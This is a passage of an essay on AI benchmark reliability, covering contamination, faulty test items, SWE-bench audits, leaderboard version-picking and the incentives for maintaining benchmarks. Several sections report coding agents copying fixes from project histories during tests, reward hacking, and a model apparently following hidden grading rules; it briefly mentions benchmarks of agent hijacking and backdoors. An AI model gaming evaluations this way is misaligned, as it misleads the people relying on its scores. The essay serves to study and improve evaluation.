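Saturation also affects groups that develop methods, because they need a test with room for improvement to evaluate a new safeguard. Rapid saturation therefore shortens the life of each benchmark but increases the need for people who build them. A group that can make a small test quickly has a stronger case for building evaluations than one that needs two years, which may do better working on a method whose existing test still has room for improvement.

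The claim that datasets outlive methods is also too broad. A set of questions for ranking the best models now often stays useful for less time than a good component such as GELU. The benchmark's design lasts longer than its questions. Five of the 60 benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' study are revised or translated versions of MMLU, and ARC Prize plans a fourth ARC-AGI for early 2027, according to Faisal.

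A benchmark can steer research even if it saturates quickly. The two ARC competitions of 2026 attracted 8,466 teams, and the winners had to open-source their solutions. Few methods papers could get that many people working on a problem in one year. But ARC Prize had around a million dollars in prize money and several years of publicity, and a new benchmark from a university group would start with neither.

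## Contamination and faulty test items

A model can also score well because its training data contained the test items or close copies of them. This problem, called contamination, makes the model look more capable than it is. Faulty items usually make a model look less capable, because correct answers are marked wrong. Either problem can make a benchmark's scores misleading well before the benchmark saturates, and people may rely on those scores for years before anyone notices.

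### How test items reach a model

In the simplest form of contamination, someone posts a benchmark's questions and answers online, a developer's crawler collects the page, and the model trains on it. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched three large text collections and found copies of items from many popular benchmarks, notably MMLU. Questions on common sense and reading comprehension turned up more often than maths or programming problems.

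Memorised answers can make a ranking meaningless. *CoEval* (2026) trained a very small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorise 200 public science questions. The small model then ranked above the much more capable GPT-4o-mini on those questions, but not on 100 new ones.

Anyone who has the training data can search it for long runs of words that also occur in the test. Outsiders rarely have the data, so they look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour, such as an ability to fill in a hidden part of a test item. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested this on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which guessed the hidden parts correctly more often for existing benchmarks than for newly written questions. A correct guess doesn't prove contamination, because a model that sees the options 10, 20 and 30 can guess 40 without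 having seen the question before.

Paraphrased test questions are harder to find in training data than exact copies. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) simulates such paraphrases by rewording questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while keeping the numbers and answers. A model that has learned the reworded version may still get the original right, but a search for matching words will miss the overlap. Software that compares meanings can catch some of these cases.

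The solutions to programming benchmarks are often public before the test exists. Builders commonly take a bug already fixed in an open-source project and ask the model to fix it again. The model may have trained on the corrected code. An agent may also find the fix during the test, in the project's history or on the web, which raises its score even if it hasn't memorised the fix. Testers can check the agent's logs for this, and prevent it by removing the project's later history and cutting off internet access.

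A developer can also raise a score without using the test items, by training on large numbers of similar tasks. Some of the gain is real skill, but it may not carry over to tasks that look a little different. The usual check is to write new tasks or change the old ones and see whether the score drops.

### GSM1k, a second exam in the same style

OpenAI published GSM8K in 2021, and by mid-2024 the best models scored over 95% on it. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI tested whether models would score as well on new questions. They had people write 2,108 problems without help from language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. After further checks, 1,205 problems remained, which the team called GSM1k.

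The comparison between GSM8K and GSM1k is fair only if both sets are equally hard, and the team checked this in several ways. Annotators who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K or 4.4 from GSM1k, so GSM1k was, if anything, slightly easier. Two older models that could not have trained on GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

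Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the models with inflated scores had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

To test whether memorisation explained the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured how predictable the exact wording of GSM8K's test questions was to each model. They summed the log probabilities of a question's tokens and divided by the number of characters. Models with higher values tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. (The paper's abstract gives the same number as a squared correlation, which would make the relationship stronger.) The wording wasn't especially predictable to Math-Shepherd, one of the models with the most inflated scores.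 The Llemma models had trained on a few GSM8K items, but their scores weren't inflated. The team suspected that some developers had trained on similar problems, or had kept whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8K.

### Models that recite the test

School arithmetic no longer challenges frontier models, but researchers have since used the same approach on coding agents. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports results on MaxxBench, which alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%.

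These drops are larger than any on GSM1k, even though DeepSWE uses tasks written from scratch to limit contamination. They are also harder to interpret, because the altered tasks may simply be more difficult. Zhang's team largely ruled out that possibility for GSM1k by timing people on both sets.

The same paper has much stronger evidence about base models. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with their answers, although none of them was in the prompt. In one programming problem it reproduced the original's misspelling "examble". The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the whole question, any options and the reference answer matched the test's.

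They then marked every leaked item wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base fell only from 78.0 to 76.5.

The adjusted score measures how much of the original is suspect, and it can badly understate what a model can do. Dividing it by the share of items that ERNIE didn't recite gives the model's score on those remaining items:

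| Benchmark | Items recited (%) | Original score (%) | Adjusted score (%) | Score on the remaining items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3 | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4 | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97 |
| GSM8K | 80.1 | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86 |

ERNIE did nearly as well on the items it didn't recite. It may be able to solve such problems without having memorised them, or it may have memorised more than the researchers could get it to recite. Its scores on these benchmarks are of little use, so its last place is not good evidence that it is the weakest of the four.

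Leaked tests are also a problem for academics who develop methods, because many start from open base models. If the base model has memorised the test, a new training technique may appear to work only because it makes the model better at recalling the answers.

Some agents' responses seem to draw on a test's hidden grading rules. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its list included all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check but the task never mentions. A musician might guess conventional ranges, so this example alone is weak evidence. But K3.1 Pro mentioned such hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor did so on only one. The paper also cites another team's finding that a K3.1 model kept following a hidden rule after the team edited the task to contradict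 it, which is hard to explain by guessing.

### Picking the best of many versions

A developer can inflate a score without any leak by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) compares this to repeatedly using the same validation set (data set aside for choosing between versions). Such selection can happen even when developers act in good faith.

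Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions, and chance moves each one's measured rating up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-rated version will look about 20 points better than it is.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, the voting site later known as LMArena, before releasing Llama 4. The site allowed a few developers to test privately and choose which scores to make public. The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. A developer can use this data to train a model to suit the site's voters.

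Part of the advantage is real, since the versions differ and choosing a good one is ordinary product development. Fresh votes after release would also remove the luck from a score, though not any special fit to the voters' tastes. But outsiders can't detect the selection from a published rating without knowing how many versions the developer tried, so leaderboard operators have to limit private tests or publish all the results.

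### Wrong answers in MMLU

The students who assembled MMLU copied its questions and answers from online sources. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked 5,700 questions by hand, 100 from each of the 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error, such as a wrong reference answer, an unclear question or more than one correct option. Error rates vary widely by subject, and 57% of the virology questions they checked were faulty.

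Some faulty questions still have a usable answer, so a model that knew everything would probably score around 94% or a little higher. The best models had passed 90% by early 2025, so faulty questions could account for much of what they still got wrong. Gema's team also found that model rankings changed in some subjects when it counted only the sound questions. An error rate of 6.5% can easily reorder leading models that are within a point or two of each other, though it is unlikely to affect the order of models ten points apart.

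WMDP used MMLU's virology questions to estimate how much harmless knowledge its unlearning method removes. So many of those questions are faulty that the estimate is rough.

### SWE-bench as a student project

In June 2023, John Yang, then a master's student at Princeton, and Carlos Jimenez sketched out SWE-bench on a whiteboard in a day. Yang recalled in Snorkel AI's podcast *Benchtalks #2* that collecting the tasks took about a month, and making the results reproducible took another three or four. OpenAI had people write the tests for HumanEval, but the students couldn't afford that, so they used real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects and tests that the projects' own programmers had written.

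For each of the 2,294 tasks, an agent receives the bug report and the code from before the fix. It writes a patch, or change to the code, without seeing the tests. The patch must pass the tests that failed before the original fix. It must also pass others that already passed, which show whether it has broken anything else.

This saved money, but the projects' programmers had written their tests to check one particular fix, not every correct fix. In one example from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a patch must produce a warning with the exact wording that the programmers chose in a discussion the agent can't see.

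OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team to remove faulty tasks from the benchmark. Ninety-three software developers checked 1,699 tasks, with three developers reviewing each one. OpenAI dropped every task in which any of the three saw a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on Verified, up from at most 16% on the original benchmark, though OpenAI acknowledged that an easier mix of tasks might explain part of the rise.

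### What the February 2026 audit counted

SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of coding ability, but by early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

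- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One test needs a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose those problems because a model had trouble with them, and an unfair test is a common reason for failing. About 82 of them are flawed. If the 362 unaudited problems were all sound, the error rate for the full 500 would be 16.4%. The true rate could be higher, but overly strict tests should be rare among problems that o3 solved every time.

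The audit would have missed most overly lenient tests because it didn't cover the problems that models passed. *SWE-ABS* (2026) wrote stronger tests for 251 of the 500 tasks. These tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches and lowered the scores of the top five agents by an average of 14.6 points. METR (2026) found that open-source maintainers would reject many patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. The direction of the overall error is uncertain, because unfair tests understate what models can do and lenient ones overstate it.

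Estimates also depend on what counts as a flaw. Epoch AI judged that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified was invalid, which is below the minimum implied by OpenAI's audit.

OpenAI also tested for contamination by having GPT-5 spend 15 turns trying to draw out what each of three models had memorized about a task. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of at least some tasks or their solutions. Gemini produced one fix almost exactly when given little more than the task's identification number. This proves that the models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores.

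Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure that by disguising the code. They renamed files and functions (`QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite`, for example), changed the order of the code, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behavior. They also reworded the bug reports. The share of tasks solved fell by 6.0 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 8.4 for GPT-5.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5.4 mini. Renaming had the largest effect, while rewording the reports made little difference.

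Some of this drop comes from familiarity with the code rather than cheating. Anyone who has worked with Django, a popular tool for building websites, finds bugs in it faster when the names are familiar. To check that the disguise itself didn't make the tasks harder, the team tried it on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4 mini's release, and the model's score didn't change. But the model solved only 19 of them, so a drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been just four or five tasks, which chance could have hidden.

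### SWE-bench Pro and the second audit

In February, OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, Scale AI's successor benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

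An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the public set. The 30% figure is therefore an estimate of the share of broken tasks in the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% from February. It may be too low because the reviewers looked only at flagged tasks.

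If the broken tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of them. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete fix would pass. In other cases, a model may have known or looked up the expected solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped the benchmark in June because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an article from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain estimates that one leading model retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro.

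OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result. Its coding agent, Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro in Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with DeepSWE, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook Anthropic's agent running Opus 4.8. But OpenAI had helped to build SWE-bench Verified and had recommended SWE-bench Pro, so both audits contradicted its earlier judgement. It also describes the flaws specifically enough for outsiders to check them. The bigger concern is that a company can choose which benchmarks to audit and when.

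### When rankings survive

Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems accepts most of the criticism of benchmarks but defends the model rankings they produce, which he considers their main product. A model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but the ranking of models is much more stable. Models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, as on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet.

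Every model in those experiments learned from the same training data. Hardt points out that this is no longer true of language models, and that a worse model may rank higher because it is better prepared for the test. He also warns about averaging over many tasks, because adding weak models to a comparison can change the order of the best ones.

Recent coding benchmarks support his warning. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro and 0% on DeepSWE, according to VentureBeat. Luu notes in *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* that OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 scores about the same as Anthropic's newer Fable 5 on DeepSWE, while Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 scores above OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 on a rival test, Senior SWE-Bench. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 on 57 tasks, lost on 22 and tied on 34. That difference is far too large to be luck, but Luu found that only one of the 113 tasks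 vaguely resembled his own work. In the SWE-ABS study, all of the top 30 agents changed rank under the stronger tests.

Hardt's argument applies best to comparisons between methods. If a researcher applies two safeguards to copies of one model, both copies have had the same exposure to the test items, so the better safeguard will usually still score higher unless one of them changes how readily the model recalls memorised answers. Comparisons between different companies' models are much less reliable.

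The argument doesn't apply to decisions that depend on the score rather than the ranking. OpenAI used SWE-bench to help judge whether a model had reached a "Medium" level of risk from autonomous behaviour. Faulty tests could keep a dangerous model below such a threshold, whatever its rank. Contamination would be the greater danger with HarmBench, because a developer could train a model to refuse the published requests, making it look safer than it is. The score matters more than the ranking for many safety benchmarks, so their builders need to take more care over leaks and errors than the builders of ordinary leaderboards.

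### What the remedies can do

Keeping test items private is the most direct protection against copying, even though hidden questions have not clearly slowed saturation. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of multilingual ability, publishes its leaderboard and a few examples but keeps the real questions secret. Testing a company's model through its API still means sending the company the questions. Zhang's team therefore kept a few GSM1k problems in reserve, and promised to release the whole set by June 2025 or once open models had mastered it.

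Private items have a serious drawback because outsiders can't find the mistakes in them. People discovered the faults in MMLU and SWE-bench because anyone could read the questions and tests. Items written by experts need checking too, since even FrontierMath turned out to contain many errors. A builder can reduce the problem by showing the items to a few independent reviewers, or by publishing each set after retiring it.

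Regularly adding new items to a benchmark lets outsiders check the old ones while the new ones stay fresh. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench do this with recent questions and programming problems. But *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that even recent questions can be contaminated, since they may closely resemble old ones. Chen and colleagues add that benchmarks built from recent bug reports tend to be small and cover fewer kinds of problem.

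A canary string is a unique random string that a benchmark's builder puts in every file. Developers can then remove any document containing it from their training data, and a model that can recite the string has evidently seen one of the files. Adding the string takes almost no effort, so every builder should do it. Filtering works only if developers run the filter and people who copy the questions also copy the string. It will also miss paraphrased questions and original source material, such as the bug fix on a project's website from which a question was made, because these won't contain the string.

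Rewriting a benchmark with new questions gives the best estimate of how inflated a score is. This is practical for school arithmetic, though even there Scale AI kept only 57% of the problems it collected. When each question takes a specialist hours to write, a rewrite takes nearly as much work as a new benchmark. Disguising existing tasks with software, as Chen's team did, takes less work but leaves any faulty tests in place.

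Hardt suggests fine-tuning every model on the same practice data before the test, so that all are equally prepared. A university group can do this with small open models, but can do it with a frontier model only if the developer allows fine-tuning. The method also wouldn't work for testing how a model behaves by default, because the model would already have been trained on practice tasks.

None of these measures corrects a wrong answer or an unfair test. Fixing these takes subject experts who will read the items one by one, and OpenAI's first audit alone needed at least 828 individual reviews. Universities have such experts and don't have a model to sell. A group that rechecks a safety benchmark already in use can correct scores that developers report today, whereas developers would first have to adopt a new benchmark.

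## Credit, careers and the upkeep of benchmarks

Rechecking an old benchmark may be useful, but a doctoral student can't easily build a career on it. People in the field often complain that machine learning researchers undervalue work on datasets, yet a few benchmark papers are among the most cited in the field. The complaint can still be right if most of the credit goes to a handful of datasets and the typical one gets very little.

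### What practitioners said about data work in 2020

The complaint is older than today's language models. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who were building AI systems for uses such as cancer detection, wildlife protection and credit assessment. They held the interviews between May and July 2020, for about 75 minutes each. Twenty-three participants were in India or worked mainly on projects there, 16 were in the United States, and 14 were in East and West Africa. Only nine worked in academia, compared with 28 in startups and 16 in large companies.

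Nearly all of them (92%) had experienced a "data cascade", in which an early problem with data causes trouble much later. In one medical robotics project, the team lost four months of data because collaborators had changed its format and nobody had recorded enough detail to interpret it. A fish-farming team kept such thorough field notes that it could save a large part of its dataset using an entry about the time of a lunch break.

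Participants tended to see data work as routine operations. According to Sambasivan and colleagues, prestige, publications and jobs went mostly to people who developed new models. The people who collected the data often had even less reason to do it well. One founder recalled a health worker in India who lost interest because careful data collection had not raised their salary of 3,000 rupees a month. Sambasivan and colleagues wanted employers and peer reviewers to reward documentation, maintenance and dataset repairs the way employers already reward good software engineering.

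The study is good evidence that the problem existed but weaker evidence about academic benchmarks. The team recruited participants partly through personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. Most participants were also collecting data for their own systems. A public benchmark can make its builders famous, but a hospital's private dataset earns no citations because outsiders can't use it.

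### How few datasets get most of the use

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how unevenly researchers used public datasets between 2015 and 2020. They took their data from Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to the datasets they used, and grouped the papers by task, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure that economists use for income inequality:

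G = (average gap in use between two datasets) / (2 × average use)

G is 0 if every dataset gets the same use and 1 if a single dataset gets all of it. Suppose a task has five datasets, which appear in 1, 1, 2, 5 and 11 papers. The average use is 4 and the average gap over the ten pairs is 4.8, so G = 4.8/(2 × 4) = 0.6. The most popular dataset gets 55% of the use, while the median dataset appears in two papers.

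That invented task is as unequal as the median real task in the study, which had a G of 0.60 by 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that G had risen by about 0.11 in five years. The increase was smaller and less certain in language processing.

Use was also concentrated by institution. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 recorded uses. A paper that used three datasets counted as three uses, and each dataset belonged to its last author's institution. The count covered 1,933 datasets, which averaged about 22 uses each. Koch and colleagues excluded datasets used only by their makers, so the true distribution was even more unequal.

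Part of the concentration came from researchers borrowing datasets made for other tasks. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets were purpose-built, but borrowed ones accounted for 57.8% of use. Image generation was an extreme case, with only about 7% of papers evaluating on a dataset made for it. Borrowing was less common in language processing, where 76.0% of the datasets in the median task were purpose-built and borrowed ones accounted for only 27.4% of use. Most safety benchmarks for chatbots are closer to language processing, so the prospects for a new one are somewhat better than the overall figures suggest.

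Koch and colleagues suspect a "Matthew effect", in which researchers choose a well-known dataset because reviewers will recognise it, even when a less famous one suits the problem better. Each new paper then makes the well-known dataset more attractive to the next researcher. If they are right, a benchmark from a little-known university has a disadvantage that better questions won't remove. But the figures don't prove the effect, since rich institutions can also afford to build larger and better datasets.

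The skew reconciles the two claims about credit, but it doesn't show that benchmarks are a worse choice than methods, because credit for papers in general is just as skewed, as Hendrycks and Woodside's citation figures showed. Neither study makes the more useful comparison, between the median benchmark paper and the median methods paper of the same age.

### Reuse since 2020

The 61 developer reports in the saturation study by Akhtar and colleagues, which mention 190 benchmarks, give a more recent view of what developers use. Sixty of these benchmarks met all the conditions for the study's final sample, such as appearing in at least five reports, being text-only and having reasonably current results.

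That fraction is not a reuse rate, because the text-only condition would have excluded even a popular benchmark of image understanding, and the paper does not report how many of the 190 appeared five times. Still, a mention in one system card clearly does not make a benchmark a standard test.

In the same study, two of the successful benchmarks, GPQA (from November 2023) and MATH-500 (a set of competition mathematics problems), had 1,180 and 2,398 citations respectively. Wei's benchmark of microscope images had 40, although its builder had also made more successful tests. Two famous examples and one obscure one can't establish how many citations a typical benchmark gets, but they give an idea of the range.

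Evidence from neighbouring fields is also mixed. Learning analytics uses data about students to study how they learn. In 204 papers from that field, *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) counted 286 uses of 172 datasets, or about 1.7 uses each. Two-thirds of the datasets came from earlier work, so researchers there do reuse data, but they don't often reuse the same datasets. *LAND* (2026), a study of datasets for brain-inspired computing, found that researchers cited roughly 14 datasets for every new one released. Those citations could be spread across many datasets or concentrated on a few.

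### A conference track for datasets

NeurIPS introduced a Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021, which gave work on datasets and benchmarks its own prestigious outlet. Koch and colleagues' paper appeared in the track that year and won one of its best paper awards, according to AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). The track had separate proceedings in its first year, but its papers now appear in the conference's main proceedings.

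The track grew quickly, from just under 500 submissions in 2021 to nearly 2,000 in 2025. It accepted a little over a third in the first year and about a quarter in 2025, close to the main conference's rate. Its reviewing rules have suited datasets better than the usual conference rules. Authors could submit under their own names, since it is hard to hide who runs a public dataset, and the original call for papers asked for a plan covering hosting, licensing and maintenance. In 2025 the organisers began to require a standard machine-readable description of each dataset.

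A student who builds a new benchmark has about the same chance of getting a paper into NeurIPS as a student with a new method, although the two groups of submissions may differ in quality. For new benchmarks, this makes Sambasivan and colleagues' earlier complaint that conferences relegated datasets to "non-mainstream tracks" much less convincing now.

Upkeep has benefited less, because reviewers can read a maintenance plan but accept the paper before anyone can tell whether the builder will follow it. Koch and colleagues welcomed the track but doubted that better incentives would be enough to spread use to datasets built outside the leading institutions. They wanted substantial funding for dataset builders at universities with fewer resources.

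### Why a repair earns less than a new benchmark

Researchers who build a new benchmark get a paper that hiring committees and reviewers can compare with other papers, and it collects citations for years. Correcting 30 answers in an existing benchmark may make results more accurate for everyone who uses it, but the correction is usually recorded only in a changelog. Hosting a benchmark is even less visible, because users notice it mainly when it stops.

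Citations also tend to go to whoever named the benchmark first. Akhtar and colleagues list MATH-500 under the 2021 paper that introduced the much larger MATH dataset, although OpenAI researchers later selected the 500 problems. Anyone who judges researchers by citation counts would credit the original team with the smaller version's popularity.

People who repair a benchmark can get around this by publishing the repaired version as a new one. Gema's team released its rechecked MMLU questions as MMLU-Redux, with a separate paper, and OpenAI released the tasks that passed its first review as SWE-bench Verified. This gives them credit and shows which version a score refers to. But the faulty original stays available, and people keep using it. Both MMLU and MMLU-Redux are in the sample of 60.

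Repairers have plenty of work to do. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, such as wrong labels, bias or contamination, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks. They also had trouble finding current scores, because many leaderboards aren't updated regularly. They left out BIG-Bench, which has hundreds of authors, because it lacked suitable leaderboard data. With so many authors, each had little personal reason to keep the results current.

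Retiring a benchmark is the upkeep task that builders have the least incentive to do. A builder who declares a benchmark obsolete gives up future citations and gets no paper for the announcement. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, observe that researchers have given far less attention to the end of a dataset's life than to its creation and maintenance.

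Withdrawing a benchmark's files may not end its use. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset that went offline in June 2019 after the *Financial Times* and independent researchers had drawn attention to privacy violations. Copies remained free to download, and other researchers kept using them in publications. Developers could likewise keep reporting reassuring scores on an outdated safety benchmark years after its builders had stopped trusting it.

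Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding at the design stage when to revise, expand or retire a benchmark. For example, the builders could promise to stop ranking models once the top five are statistically tied in two successive updates. Such a rule takes little effort to write, and it's easier to agree on before anyone has built a reputation on the benchmark.

### How 24 benchmarks scored on upkeep

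*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria drawn from earlier research and from interviews with more than 20 people, including policymakers, developers and benchmark builders. The benchmarks included several safety-related tests, such as TruthfulQA, BBQ and MACHIAVELLI. At least two team members reviewed each benchmark. A benchmark got 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning the issue without addressing it, and 0 otherwise.

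| Stage | What the criteria cover | Average score (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Purpose, choice of measure, reference points such as human performance | 10.7 |
| Implementation | Working code, scripts to repeat the results, statistical uncertainty | 6.1 |
| Documentation | Data collection, limitations, instructions, licence | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | Recently checked code, a way to report problems, a named contact | 9.7 |

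The builders did worst on the work that lets other people check their results. For 14 of the 24 benchmarks, they had neither tested the same model repeatedly nor reported the statistical uncertainty of the scores. If a model gets 71% on one run and 74% on another, a reader who sees only the 74% may mistake luck for progress. Of the 24 benchmarks, 17 had no easy-to-run script for repeating the published results and four had a script for only some of the results, which leaves three whose results an outsider could readily repeat in full.

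The maintenance score looks respectable, but its criteria are easy to meet. A benchmark can get full marks if it has a feedback channel, a contact person and code that someone has checked within the past year, even if nobody ever corrects a wrong answer. Reuel and colleagues left out retirement because they couldn't assess it for benchmarks still in use. They also didn't judge whether each benchmark measures what it claims to, which would have required experts in every subject. Their assessment is therefore mainly useful for finding missing basics.

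MMLU got the lowest score of all, 5.5 out of 15, compared with 11.0 for GPQA. Developers reported results on both for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini without explaining the difference in quality. A benchmark can therefore become a standard test without good upkeep, though one example can't show how often this happens. When it does happen, the builders have little reason to repair the benchmark, since they haven't lost users by neglecting it.

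Reuel and colleagues point out that some of the missing basics, such as naming a contact or documenting code, take little time to add. Repeating the tests is cheap for multiple-choice questions but not for agents, so a small group testing agents may have to report uncertainty from fewer runs or a smaller set of tasks.

### Prizes and grants

The largest prize specifically for safety benchmarks was CAIS's SafeBench competition, supported by Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Entries closed in February 2025, and in April the competition awarded $250,000 to eight benchmarks. Three received $50,000 each: AgentDojo, which tests whether text planted in an agent's sources can hijack the agent; Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking competitions; and BackdoorLLM, which covers hidden triggers planted in models. The other five received $20,000 each, including BioLP-bench, the laboratory-protocol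 test that xAI names in its safety framework.

These sums are small compared with the cost of a difficult benchmark. WMDP cost more than $200,000, which is most of the prize fund. A $20,000 prize would cover about 15 months of fees for running twenty new agents a year through the Princeton team's eight benchmarks, leaving nothing to pay for software repairs. Prizes also reward work already done, so they help most when a group can find the money to start elsewhere.

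A prize doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the winning dataset, either. In the learning-analytics study, one winner of that field's dataset prize appeared in only one paper. Two other winners each appeared in six, well above the average of 1.7, but the judges may have picked datasets that researchers would have used anyway.

Grants can pay for work in advance. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents in 2023. In 2025 it asked for better capability evaluations more broadly, including the infrastructure for running them. Infrastructure grants come closer than prizes to funding upkeep, because several benchmarks can share the same software and engineers.

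Governments have a longer history of funding benchmarks. Koch and colleagues trace benchmarking in machine learning to government funders who, after the "AI winter" of the 1980s, wanted to know what they were getting for their grants. Today public money reaches evaluation research mostly through ordinary grants and fellowships. The saturation study by Akhtar and colleagues, for instance, acknowledges support from the US National Science Foundation, Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and a German ministry. It also lists OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, so some of the money for studying benchmarks comes from companies with models to promote.

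Several of the awards behind that study are fellowships for individual researchers. They can pay a student to build or study a benchmark, but the support ends when the student leaves, which may be just as the benchmark is gaining users. Research grants also usually end after a few years. Upkeep therefore needs its own budget line, with a named person responsible and enough money to rerun the tests. Applicants have an incentive to leave that line out, because reviewers may prefer a proposal for two new benchmarks to one for maintaining an old benchmark.

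### Advice for a student and for a tenured group

Building a benchmark is no longer clearly a worse career choice for a doctoral student than developing a method. The NeurIPS track is a good place to publish one, and a successful benchmark can attract a great deal of attention. But most datasets get little use, so the student should choose a project that would be worth publishing even if nobody adopted the benchmark. A project meets that standard if it reveals a new kind of failure in current models or includes a safeguard that reduces the failure it measures.

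The student should also account for the benchmark's upkeep. Two weeks of repairs a year for five years would add ten weeks to the project, most of them after graduation. Code for a widely used method can also need maintenance, but its author can more easily leave the published version alone. If a well-kept benchmark for the problem already exists, a student who works on a method benefits from someone else's upkeep.

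Students who build a benchmark can limit the work of maintaining it by keeping it small, placing it with an established host, naming a second contact who has a permanent job, and publishing a rule for when to retire the benchmark. Auditing an existing benchmark is another good project, provided the audit produces a result as well as a list of corrections, as the MMLU audit by Gema's team did.

A tenured professor has more freedom to do work that brings little credit, because they won't lose their job for publishing fewer papers. They can also keep a benchmark going as students come and go. Their group's comparative advantage may therefore lie in maintaining safety benchmarks that developers already use, especially if it can pay one engineer to look after several at once. The group still has to make sure that its students have time to write their own papers and don't spend their doctorates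 answering bug reports.

Tenured academics also decide much of what counts as an achievement, because they sit on hiring committees, review grants and write references. If a committee asked candidates for their most useful benchmark repair as well as their most cited paper, students would have a reason to fix benchmarks.

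## Evaluation teams inside AI companies and the role left to outsiders

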